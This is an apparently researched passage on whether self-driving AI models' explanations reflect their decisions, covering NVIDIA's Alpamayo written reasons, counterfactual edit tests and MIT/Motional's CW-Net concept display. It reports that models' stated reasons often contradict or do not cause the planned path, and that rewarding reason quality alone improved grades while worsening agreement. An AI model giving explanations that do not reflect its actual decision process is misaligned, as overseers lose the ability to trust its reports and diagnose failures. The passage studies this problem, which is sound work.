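Human judges saw only small differences. Across 250 video clips, a majority of three judges accepted 66.0% of the explanations with matched attention, 64.0% of the rationalisations and 62.4% of the explanations with shared attention. The gap between matched attention and rationalisation is five clips. The judges rated whether a reason suited the video, and a good rationalisation can suit it as well as a true explanation.

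The reasons in the training data came from onlookers, a weakness that Omeiza and colleagues noted in public driving videos. The researchers trained the controller first and froze it while training the generator, so the text never affected the driving.

Later systems used language models. DriveGPT4, from 2023, was trained on data from BDD-X to answer questions about driving videos and predict the car's speed and steering. That year, the British self-driving company Wayve presented LINGO-1, which commented on driving but did not control the car. LINGO-2 followed in 2024 and combined commentary with driving. Wayve's researchers also created LingoQA, a set of questions about short driving videos, which developers still use to compare models.

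### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a family of vision-language-action models called Alpamayo. Anyone can download them, so outside researchers have been able to test whether the reasons the models write affect how they drive.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the original Alpamayo model. The model receives camera images and a record of the car's recent motion, and can also take a navigation instruction. A language model turns these into a short text, called a chain of causation, that states a driving decision and its cause. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* gives an example from the later Alpamayo 1.5: "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones."

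A smaller network, the action expert, then produces a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. It learns to do this by removing random noise. In training, a program mixes the human driver's actual acceleration and steering values, a, with noise, ε:

aₜ = ta + (1 − t)ε

The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the correct values. Suppose the driver's acceleration was −2 metres per second squared and the random noise value is 1. At t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 and the correct direction is −3. Moving in that direction for the remaining 0.75 gives 0.25 − 2.25 = −2, the driver's value. On the road, the action expert starts from pure noise and reaches a path in several small steps.

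*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert has access to everything the language model has processed, including the written reason, the images and the car's past motion. The reason can therefore influence the path, but the action expert could also plan from the images without using it.

Writing out the reason takes up most of the computing time. In NVIDIA's test, the model took 99 milliseconds to go from images to a path, and writing a 40-token reason took 70 of those. Tokens are the words or parts of words that a language model produces one by one.

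### How NVIDIA made the reasoning data

NVIDIA found three faults in earlier collections of driving explanations. Some were vague, such as advice to be cautious. Others mentioned irrelevant facts, such as sunny weather, or gave causes that had not yet happened when the driver acted. NVIDIA's own process has five steps:

1. Select video clips in which the driver makes a clear decision.
2. Find the moment of the decision, usually half a second before the car's behaviour changes.
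3. List what was visible in the previous two seconds that could have influenced the driver.
4. Watch the next six seconds and choose the driver's decision from a fixed list, with at most one decision about speed and one about steering.
5. Write a text linking the decision to its causes.

The dataset contains 700,000 video segments. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced most of the labels, and NVIDIA aimed to have people check or write about a tenth. GPT-5 also graded the labels, and its grades matched human ones 92% of the time.

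This process prevents labels from citing events the driver could not have seen. But the labels still come from onlookers, as in BDD-X, so they may not match what caused the network's decisions.

### Training the text and path together

In the first of three training stages, the language model learns to predict paths. The program converts each path into 128 numbers, two for each point, and the model learns to output them as if they were words.

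In the second stage, the model learns to write a reason followed by a path. Training raises the probability of the correct pair, which splits into two parts:

log P(reason, path | scene) = log P(reason | scene) + log P(path | scene, reason)

The last term lets the model use the reason when it predicts the path. But the term can also be high if the model ignores the reason and predicts the path from the scene, so this stage doesn't force the model to use the reason.

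The third stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several reasons and paths for each scene and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score combines three rewards:

- **Reasoning:** Another AI model grades the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label.
- **Agreement:** A rule-based program gives 1 if the text matches the path in both speed and steering, and 0 if it does not.
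- **Driving:** The path scores better if it is smooth, avoids collisions and stays close to the human driver's.

NVIDIA tested different combinations on a small version of the model:

| Training | Average path error | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
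| Reasoning, agreement and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded its model only for the quality of its written reasons, the reasons got better grades but matched the car's path less often. A developer looking only at the grades would have thought the explanations had improved. Adding a reward for agreement between the reasons and the path fixed this and made the paths more accurate. But the agreement score appears to measure the same thing that training rewarded, so it needs an independent check.

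### Do written reasons improve driving?

NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a model trained on the same clips to produce only paths. Each model predicted six paths per scene, and the researchers measured how far the best one was from the human driver's. In difficult scenes, the average distance fell from 0.994 metres without reasons to 0.868 metres with them. In a broader set of scenes, it fell from 0.834 to 0.794 metres.

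The models also drove through 75 difficult scenes in a simulator. The model that wrote out its reasons left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the model that didn't. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scene. The average distance between incidents that were the car's own fault hardly changed. NVIDIA also had a test car drive through city streets without human intervention, but that test did not compare driving with and without reasons.

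These results are reasonable evidence that training on reasons helps in difficult scenes, but they don't show how. Learning to write about cones and pedestrians may improve how the network processes images, and that benefit could remain even if it stopped writing reasons.

A model can drive well in the same simulator without written reasons or a large language model. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-based model that scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. It has 68 million parameters (the values a network learns in training), compared with about 10 billion for Alpamayo 1.5. The models differ in too many other ways for this to show that written reasons are useless.

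NVIDIA has since released larger and smaller versions. Alpamayo 2 Super, from August 2026, has 34 billion parameters and can use seven cameras. NVIDIA reports a path error of 0.911 metres on difficult scenes, almost the same as the 0.916 metres of Alpamayo 1.5. Its simulator score was somewhat better, at 1.50 compared with 1.37, but the margins of error overlap.

The newest version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has 2 billion parameters and runs on a computer inside the car. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), it writes reasons only when needed, which saves computing time in routine driving. A separate model, AlpaJudge, grades the reasons and supplies rewards for training. In December 2026, NVIDIA presented Alpamayo 2 Edge as suitable for industrial vehicles and mobile robots too.

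### What would show that the text explains the driving?

NVIDIA promotes the written reasons as a way to see why a car acted and to find the source of a failure. That is a stronger claim than saying the text is sensible, and it needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The reason is sensible | People or a reliable automated judge find that it fits the scene |
| The text describes what the car will do | The stated manoeuvre matches the path much more often than chance |
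| The text influences the path | Changing its meaning, with the images unchanged, moves the path in the way the new text requires |
| The named object influenced the car | Removing the object changes the path, while removing an irrelevant object does not |
| Writing reasons improves driving | The same model drives better when it writes them than when it does not |

A high score for reasoning supports only the first claim. On NVIDIA's own reasoning benchmark, the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored higher than Alpamayo 2 Super (0.502 against 0.433), even though GPT-5.5 had no part in planning the manoeuvres it explained.

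### Removing the reasons

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasons affect planning by training driving models with different information removed. They built a dataset of about 50,000 driving situations, with reasons written by GPT-4.1. Each model could receive camera images and a text description of the car's speed, recent motion and route. The table shows how the main versions scored in simulation over three seconds (higher is better).

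| Information and output | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Images and car data, with written reasons | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images and car data, without reasons | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Car data only, without reasons | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images only, with written reasons | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Removing the reasons, or both the reasons and the images, made almost no difference to how well the models drove, but removing the car data made them drive much worse. The models had learned to continue the car's recent motion, which usually works for three seconds.

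The researchers also replaced the decision in a finished reason with an incompatible one from another scene, and the driving score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. In another test, they reversed the sideways part of the car's recorded motion but did not change the images. The planned manoeuvre changed direction to follow the false record. In every sample they inspected, the text still gave the correct direction for the scene, so it contradicted the planned path.

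Song and colleagues conclude that the reasons are a by-product of training and do not cause the plan. The evidence is strong for their models but weaker for written reasoning in general, because a model can pass their test without seeing the road, which leaves little for reasoning to improve. NVIDIA found that written reasoning helped most in difficult scenes.

Reinforcement learning did not fix the problem in Song's experiments, but the rewards covered only the car's position, its speed and the format of the answer. No reward depended on whether the reason matched the path, so the experiments did not test NVIDIA's remedy.

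*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two other tests of driving models. The models' paths barely changed when researchers inserted contradictory reasons, or when they removed the reasons but kept the images and the car's past motion. This is consistent with a network that produces the text alongside the path without using it to plan.

### Editing the reasons

A test that removes a reason can miss its influence if the images alone lead to the same path. A better test gives the model a reason that conflicts with the images.

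In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons written by four finished models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. Each model then planned a path from the edited reason. Some edits deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. Others changed the decision, for example from moving left to moving right, or inserted a decision from another scene.

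Any change of wording might disturb the path slightly, so the researchers also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning. They calculated the effect of an edit as:

effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 metres, the effect is the difference, 0.6 metres. For scale, the movement of the path was also measured with the cameras blanked. The table gives the results in metres.

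| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Both models seem to depend on having some text in the usual place, but the driving information in it has little effect. In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.639 metres, or 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the reason moved it hardly any more than paraphrasing did.

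Manalu and colleagues describe this as weak coupling, but blanking the cameras is a drastic change to compare against. For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the end of the path about 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which could matter a great deal on a narrow road. A safe car should also override some false reasons. If the written reason is that the road is clear but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should stop. This means the text is only one influence on the path and cannot fully explain it.

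The measurements also show only how far the path moved, not whether it moved in the direction the new text required. A car that swerved left after reading "nudge right" would count as strongly influenced by the text.

### Comparing the stated and actual direction

The researchers tested direction separately, using reasons they had not edited. In scenes where a model's text stated a move to the left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side. On one dataset, AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance.

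AutoVLA's text therefore predicts the car's direction well, although changing the text's meaning has little effect on the path. This is probably because the text and the path both follow from the same images and car data. A passenger could use such text to anticipate a turn, but an engineer could not rely on it to find out why the car turned.

The Alpamayo result is worrying, but the test may exaggerate the problem. Many of Alpamayo's sideways moves are small. NVIDIA's list of decisions includes a "nudge", in which the car briefly moves over to pass an obstacle and then returns. A car could nudge correctly and finish on neither side, or finish on the opposite side because the road bends. A fairer test would compare the car's path with the centre of the lane throughout the manoeuvre.

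Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's agreement score of 0.85 unless the two tests measure very different things. NVIDIA's score came from a much smaller model, covered speed as well as steering, and included scenes in which the car went straight. The version of Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu's team tested had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Alpamayo 1.5 had, but its stated directions were no more reliable.

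Words about speed may also affect the path more than words about direction. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) cites a test of a robot-control model whose actions changed when researchers altered the objects named in its reasoning, but not when they altered spatial terms. If Alpamayo 1.5 works similarly, replacing "stop" with "proceed" could change its path much more than replacing "left" with "right". Manalu's team could check this by reporting results for speed and direction edits separately.

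### Removing an object from the scene

Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images. They erased the object a model had named in its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo 1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA.

The new reasons consistently stopped mentioning the missing object. This is good evidence that the text depends on what the cameras show and that the model isn't simply repeating common phrases. But the paths did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would move right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. After the researchers removed the truck, it wrote that it would move left because a vehicle was entering from the right, though the path stayed almost the same.

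The paper gives examples of such mismatches but doesn't report how often they occur. A complete test would also remove objects not named in the stated reason. If removing one of these changed the path more than removing the named object, the stated reason would give the wrong cause, even if it matched the path.

### The case for written reasons

Supporters can reply that the faults come from training and that better rewards could correct them. The agreement score of NVIDIA's small model rose from 0.62 to 0.85, which supports this view. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists other systems with similar rewards, including WorkDrive, which compares the stated steering manoeuvre with the planned path.

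*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a program called Pinocchio that checks for contradictions between what the car observes, the steps of its reasoning and its action. Training then rewards the model for avoiding these contradictions. The paper reports more consistent reasoning and more robust driving in unusual scenes, which suggests that developers can make a model's reasons more consistent without making its driving worse.

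But a model can earn the same reward for agreement by planning the path from the reason or by planning it from the images and writing a reason that fits. AutoVLA shows that text can match the path closely while its meaning has little influence on it. To show that the reward makes the text influence the path, researchers would have to edit the model's reasons both before and after this training and find that the path follows the edits more closely afterwards. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to more kinds of edit than Alpamayo-R1, which is encouraging, but its stated directions were no more accurate.

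The agreement that Alpamayo's language model learns from the reward may also not carry over completely to the road. *Alpamayo-R1* says that reinforcement learning benefits from having the language model output paths as numbers, but when the car drives, a separate action expert produces the path.

Writing out reasons could improve a model's driving even if the text explains its decisions poorly. A student may solve a problem better after making notes, even if the notes leave out the step that mattered. To test this in Alpamayo, researchers could compare a model that never trained on reasons, one that trained on them but doesn't write them while driving, and one that trained on them and does write them while driving. If the last two drove equally well, any benefit would come from training, and the car could save time by not writing them.

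Imperfect text can still be useful if it is checked, for example by a monitor that compares each stated manoeuvre with the planned path and warns an engineer when they disagree. The monitor would catch a planned right turn when the text says "left", but it would miss a left turn made for an unstated reason. To prevent that, designers would have to make the driving software rely on the stated reason, for example by giving it no other information about the scene.

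## A self-driving car that displays the concepts it acts on

CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) makes a car's planner choose its path using a short list of readable concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A screen shows the same concepts to the person in the driver's seat. An Alpamayo model can plan from its camera images regardless of the reason it writes, but the last stage of CW-Net receives only the concept scores. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional built CW-Net. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) described it in the preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the final version on 2 September 2026.

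This design ensures that every displayed reason plays a part in the planner's decision. It doesn't guarantee that a concept's name matches what its score measures, or that the planner, rather than another part of the car, applied the brakes.

### How the original planner chooses a path

The team adapted its planner from DriveIRL, which Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) had tested in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip and described in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. DriveIRL works in three stages:

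1. **Generating paths.** The program usually creates 50 to 150 candidate paths. They follow the route at different rates of acceleration, from hard braking at 5 metres per second squared to speeding up at 1.5.
2. **Removing unsafe paths.** A filter with hand-written rules discards any path that could lead to a collision, given simple assumptions about what other road users will do.
3. **Scoring the rest.** A neural network gives each remaining path a score, r, and the car follows the path with the highest one.

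Only the scoring is learned. The network trains on about 556 hours of skilled human driving, and training adjusts it so that the path the human took becomes more probable:

P(path) = exp(r(path)) / Σ exp(r(other path))

The sum in the denominator covers all the candidate paths. If two paths score 2 and 1, the probability of the first is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%.

DriveIRL's score is already a sum, r = Σ wᵢyᵢ. Each term corresponds to one feature of the path, such as the time to a possible collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead or how sharply the acceleration changes. Phan-Minh and colleagues call these features relatively interpretable. But the network mixes information between the features before it calculates each yᵢ, so the number for time to collision can also reflect the speed limit. A safety driver in moving traffic could also do little with a list of such numbers.

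### Putting concepts between the network and the score

In general form, a planner like this has an encoder, f, which turns the scene and one candidate path into a list of numbers, z. A scoring layer, h, turns z into a score, s:

z = f(scene, path), s = h(z)

The numbers in z have no names, so nobody can read a reason from them. CW-Net keeps the encoder and replaces the scoring layer with two parts. A concept classifier, g, turns z into one score for each concept, and a new scoring layer, q, uses only those concept scores:

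c = g(z), s = q(c)

The car still follows the path with the highest s. It has to calculate the concept scores separately for each path, because if the concepts had the same scores for every path, the scoring layer would give every path the same s.

The network has to learn two things, which training can combine in one quantity to minimise. In simplified form:

L = L_driving + λL_concepts

L_driving is high when the network ranks the paths badly, L_concepts is high when the concept scores disagree with the labels, and λ sets how much the labels count. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers used 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes and designed CW-Net to imitate the decisions of existing planners. Such labels can come from programs as well as people. For example, the DriveIRL dataset already had tags for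 scenarios in which the car was stopped, slow, turning or at an intersection.

Machine-learning researchers call this design a concept bottleneck, because everything that affects the output must pass through the concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. Their models first predicted features of a bird, such as wing colour, and then used those features to identify the species.

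CW-Net's direct predecessor, PW-Net (Prototype-Wrapper Network), uses examples instead of concepts. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* describes how PW-Net wraps around an existing neural network and forces it to base each action on prototypes, which are example situations that people have chosen and can recognise. A turn is then explained by the situation's resemblance to a known example of turning. Someone has to pick the examples, which isn't feasible in every domain. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that finds them automatically, but leaves tests in driving simulators to future work. Concepts suit a car better in one respect, because a driver can read "approaching stopped vehicle" at a glance but would have to guess which of the many features in an example scene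 matter.

### Two paths and three concepts

The concepts determine the car's choice. Suppose, for example, that a car can either keep its speed or brake, and that the new scoring layer multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results.

| Concept | Weight | Score if the car carries on | Score if it brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | −4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Close to cyclist | −5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
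| Making progress | +2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The two totals are:

- **Carry on:** (−4 × 0.8) + (−5 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.9) = −1.9
- **Brake:** (−4 × 0.2) + (−5 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.2) = −0.9

The car brakes, because −0.9 is the higher score. If the first concept had scored 0.1 for both paths, carrying on would have scored 0.9 and braking −0.5, so the car would have carried on. The stopped-vehicle concept therefore caused the braking, even if the classifier was wrong and the road ahead is empty.

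The cyclist concept has the largest weight in the table but does not affect the choice, because it adds −0.5 to both totals. It would still have no effect if a cyclist were riding beside the car and the concept scored 0.9 for both paths. A screen that showed the highest concept scores would then display "close to cyclist", and the driver might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the car was braking for the cyclist. To identify the deciding concept, the program would have to compare how much each concept adds to each path's total. Here the stopped-vehicle concept counts against carrying on by 4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.4 points, and progress counts in favour by 1.4. Such a comparison would be a contrastive explanation, and CW-Net's design makes it easy to calculate.

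### Three unexpected stops

Accounts differ on where the team tested CW-Net. MIT AeroAstro says the road tests took place on a private track, while Tomov, a Motional engineer who helped lead the research, mentions both a private track and public roads around Las Vegas. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, which draws on the *Nature* paper, adds that a person was driving when the team recorded the public-road footage used in one of its studies. The accounts are consistent if the car drove itself on the track and a person drove it on public roads to collect data. In that case, the surprising stops happened on the track, with a safety driver ready to take over.

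In one case, the car stopped near parked vehicles. The planner might avoid passing close to any vehicle, or it might mistake a parked car for stopped traffic and wait for it to move, but an onlooker can't tell which from the stop alone. These faults need different repairs, and a driver who knew which one it was could predict whether steering further away would help. Concepts can distinguish these faults because being close to a vehicle and approaching a stopped one are different concepts.

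But the version of CW-Net in this case ran beside the original planner. The classifier produced concepts from the planner's internal numbers while the original scoring layer chose the path. The explanation was therefore post-hoc, so the case isn't evidence that the displayed concepts controlled the car, though it can still show that a driver found them useful.

The display also helped explain why the car stopped beside a traffic cone. The safety driver had blamed the cone, but the car kept stopping there after the researchers removed it. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. Tomov attributes the stops to the experimental planner, which had learned from its training data to respond as if a stopped vehicle were ahead. He writes that the explanation helped the researchers predict the stops and eventually fix the problem.

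Removing the cone gives good evidence that it didn't cause the stop, but doesn't confirm that the phantom vehicle did. Engineers could test that directly by replaying the recording, lowering only the stopped-vehicle score and seeing whether the planner drives on. CW-Net allows this experiment, which would be harder with written reasons, because it represents every concept as a number that engineers can change.

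They should also run the original planner, with its old scoring layer, on the same recording to see whether the fault was there before the researchers added the concepts. Tomov attributes the fault to the planner, but CW-Net's classifier is part of the software that chooses the path. If the classifier wrongly detects a stopped vehicle, it can make the car brake where the original planner would not have.

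The third case is the most serious because the car appeared to behave correctly. It stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low. Tomov reports that the driver became more cautious around the cyclist after noticing the low score.

Later analysis showed that the caution was justified, because the planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist. A backup system had braked when the car got too close. MIT AeroAstro writes that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. According to The Rundown's more exact account of the paper, the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists. DriveIRL's published design does consider cyclists, so the fault was in how the team had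 configured one experimental version.

Without the display, each successful stop would have given the driver another reason to trust the planner. The low score reduced that trust before anyone knew the full cause, as calibrated trust requires. An engineer could have found the same fault by checking the planner's list of inputs, but only after suspecting something was wrong.

### The effect on driving

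Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving performance differed by less than 1% from that of leading driving algorithms. The difference could have been larger, because a planner that works from a few concepts loses any detail they leave out. A company would be unlikely to accept noticeably worse driving in return for explanations, so this is a good result for the method.

However, two planners with the same average score can still brake in different places. The displayed concepts explain the planner that is running, which has the new scoring layer. They explain the original planner only as far as the two agree, and the scenes where they disagree may include the rare failures that engineers most want to understand. Tomov also says the tests used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps. That made it a good subject for finding faults, but its fault rate is weak evidence about Motional's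 current cars.

### When the labels are wrong

The Rundown notes that the *Nature* paper's supplementary results show errors in classifying concepts, so a label on the display doesn't prove what is on the road. The classifier's precision, which is how often a concept is present when the classifier marks it, is an important measure for a driver.

High precision is hard to achieve for rare events. In the DriveIRL dataset, only 6.2% of scenarios had the tag "close". Suppose a classifier found about 80% of those and wrongly marked 10% of the others. These rates are invented, but in 1,000 scenarios they would give the following counts:

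| | Classifier marks it | Classifier does not mark it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Concept absent | 94 | 844 | 938 |

The display would show the concept 144 times and be right 50 times, a precision of about 35%. It would still be informative, because the chance that the concept is present rises from about 6% to 35% when the display shows it. But a driver who took each label as fact would be wrong about two times in three.

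A strong defense of CW-Net is that drivers can see cyclists and stopped vehicles for themselves, and need it only to show what the planner is responding to. Its errors are sometimes the most useful part. In the cone case, a false "approaching stopped vehicle" led researchers to the fault. A count of errors doesn't distinguish whether an explanation is accurate about the road from whether it is accurate about the planner. If the classifier wrongly reports a stopped vehicle and the planner brakes because of it, the explanation still correctly describes why the planner braked.

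The reply holds only if the score measures the same thing each time, and nobody can tell that from the label. If the "approaching stopped vehicle" score sometimes rises for a stopped vehicle and sometimes for a sharp bend, a driver who sees it can't tell which one the planner is responding to.

### Information that leaks past the labels

Kenny says in MIT's announcement that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions" and that this provides certain guarantees about the explanations. This is true of the concept scores in the version where the scoring layer receives only the concepts, because the planner can't rank one path above another unless their concept scores differ. The claim is much stronger than anything researchers have shown for the written explanations that driving models produce.

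But the driver reads the names of the concepts, and a concept's score can contain information that its name does not cover. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that this problem, called leakage, can occur in concept bottleneck models.

The number of candidate paths makes some leakage hard to avoid. If each of the three concepts in the worked example could only be present or absent, there would be eight possible combinations. A planner like DriveIRL may have 100 paths to rank, many differing only in how hard the car brakes. Most would share a combination with other paths, and the scoring layer could not rank those paths against each other without decimal scores for the concepts. If one path scores 0.71 on "close to cyclist" and another scores 0.68, the first might pass slightly closer to the cyclist, which a driver would accept as part of the concept. The difference might also come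 from the curve of the road or the speed of a van behind, and the display would look the same.

Training can encourage this. Kenny and colleagues trained the concept classifier and the scoring layer together, so training adjusted the classifier both to match the labels and to give the scoring layer any information that helped rank the paths. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" could become a general signal for braking, because stopped vehicles are a common reason to brake. The phantom vehicle beside the cone might then reflect some other reason to brake that no available concept described better.

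CW-Net drove about as well as leading algorithms even though its classifier made mistakes. One possible reason is leakage, where the scores carry information beyond the labels. But the same result could occur without leakage. A score can be informative even when the cut-off that turns it into a yes or no is badly placed, and many paths in ordinary traffic may be easy to rank with very little information.

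Engineers could measure how much the extra information matters by removing it, for example by rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the scoring layer and measuring how much worse the car drives. A gentler test replaces a score with one from another scene where the concept has the same label. If the chosen path changed a lot, the planner must have been using something in the score besides the stated concept. Training the classifier first and freezing it before training the scoring layer would remove the pressure to encode extra information in the scores, but it might make the car drive worse.

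What a concept score means also depends on the information the encoder receives. If a planner gets no information about cyclists, its score for "close to cyclist" can only reflect things that tend to accompany them, such as the type of road. The score was low in the track test, which led the driver to the right conclusion. On a road where cyclists are common, the same planner might have produced a high score without any information about the cyclist in front of it.

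### The rest of the car

CW-Net's concepts explain which path the planner preferred, but several other parts of the car can change what it does next. In the cyclist case, the car braked because a backup system overrode the planner. This contradicts Tomov's statement that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it".

One of these is Lab2Car, the software the team used to run CW-Net on the road. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a wrapper that lets researchers test experimental planners safely. It treats the planner's path as a rough sketch and combines it with the map and the predicted movements of other road users to calculate limits on where the car may be at each moment. A second program then finds a smooth path that stays within those limits and, where possible, close to the sketch.

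These limits can greatly change the car's behaviour. In simulations with a planner called Urban Driver, the car averaged 0.057 front collisions per scenario when it followed the sketch and ignored obstacles, but 0.008 with one of the full versions of Lab2Car. The average distance travelled also fell from 215 to 136 metres, so the wrapper was often slowing or stopping the car when the planner would have kept driving.

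Heim and colleagues also used Lab2Car with a simple search-based planner that ignores moving obstacles. The car drove 641 metres on public roads in Las Vegas without the safety driver having to prevent a collision, because Lab2Car made it yield to traffic that the planner ignored. A display connected to the planner would have shown no reason for yielding, though to a passenger the car would have seemed to understand the traffic around it.

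The safety driver in the cyclist case needed to know about three parts of the car:

| Part of the car | What it did | What the concept display could show |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detected the cyclist | Nothing, because this information never reached the planner |
| Planner | Chose a path that would have hit the cyclist | A low score for "close to cyclist" |
| Backup braking | Stopped the car | Nothing |

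The display covered only the planner, and the driver had to infer that something was wrong when the car stopped successfully despite a low score. The driver noticed this on a test track, where the same event happened repeatedly. A single stop in busy traffic would be easier to misread.

In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff proposes a way to explain a vehicle made of several parts. Each part keeps its own log and has its own explainer, which uses a method suited to that part. For example, a planner's explainer might list rejected options, while an image classifier's might mark up a picture. The person asks questions through a single interface, which passes each one to the right explainer and leaves out of the answers what the person already knows.

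An answer can also refer to another part of the system, so that the person can trace the cause back. In Winikoff's example, an investigator asks why a car did not stop before hitting a pedestrian. The answer is that another car was close behind and no other manoeuvre was possible. By asking further questions, the investigator learns that the car prioritised avoiding other vehicles because the image software had failed to recognise a person carrying packages as human.

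In the cyclist case, such an interface could show that the backup system braked because the planner's path led towards the cyclist, and that the planner had no information about cyclists. The simplest part to build would be a tag on each action that identifies the software responsible. With a light marked "backup braking" next to CW-Net's concepts, the safety driver would have known most of what the later analysis found.

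More complicated decisions are difficult to tag because no single part of the car makes the whole decision. In Winikoff's example, one part rejects braking, a second rules out changing lanes, and a third selects slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option. "Why not" questions are even harder to answer, because the logs must include actions that the car evaluated but did not take. Winikoff also wants the interface to hide the car's internal structure, so that the person deals with one system. This may suit passengers, but a safety driver has to know whether the planner or the last line of defence stopped the car.

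### What the drivers and online participants show

The track cases involved few drivers, and the researchers chose them because they were revealing, but they are convincing as demonstrations. In the cone and cyclist cases, a trained driver held a specific false belief, the display gave a reason to doubt it, and a later check found that the belief was wrong. It matters that these explanations came from the software planning the car's path, because earlier studies in cars had mostly used messages that researchers wrote or a hidden human driver.

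Three cases can't show how often the display helps. The display may also have led drivers to false conclusions that nobody investigated, particularly if many of its labels were wrong. Drivers who watch a car stop at the same spot several times will get better at predicting the next stop even without a display. Because there was no comparison group without one, the cases can't show whether the explanations helped more than practice alone. The drivers were also professionals who expected the car to fail.

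The team ran online studies to test more people. The Rundown reports that one had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and that another included 99 people in its analysis, all of whom had passed attention checks. The second study compared the concepts with information about the car's speed and steering, which is a fairer test than a comparison with an empty screen. People predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events.

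The 99-person study used the public-road recordings, in which a person was driving. If participants had to predict how the car moved, they were predicting a human driver's choices. The concepts could have helped them notice a stopped vehicle or a cyclist without teaching them anything about the planner. That would still improve their situation awareness, but it differs from the understanding the safety driver gained in the cyclist case.

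The researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. According to The Rundown, they acknowledge that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, and that a commercial version would have to avoid distracting them. They plan to add concepts and try other ways of training the network. More concepts would make the existing labels less misleading, since a planner with a separate concept for sharp bends would be less likely to represent them as "approaching stopped vehicle". But a longer list would take longer to read, and a safety driver may have only a second or two to decide whether to brake.

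## How to measure whether an explanation improved understanding

Researchers have assessed whether people understand a vehicle after reading its explanations by asking them to rate their own understanding, agree or disagree with a statement about the vehicle, predict what it will do next, or take over when it makes a mistake. The results can conflict, because a person may feel well informed but predict the vehicle's behavior badly, or predict it well but react too late to a mistake.

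| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding | Whether people found an explanation clear and felt they had learned from it | Whether what they believe is true | The 2018 underwater-vehicle experiment by Chiyah Garcia and colleagues |
| Agreement with a statement | Whether people hold one belief, such as that a route is the best available | Whether they worked it out or just trusted the machine | The commanders who judged a rescue robot's routes |
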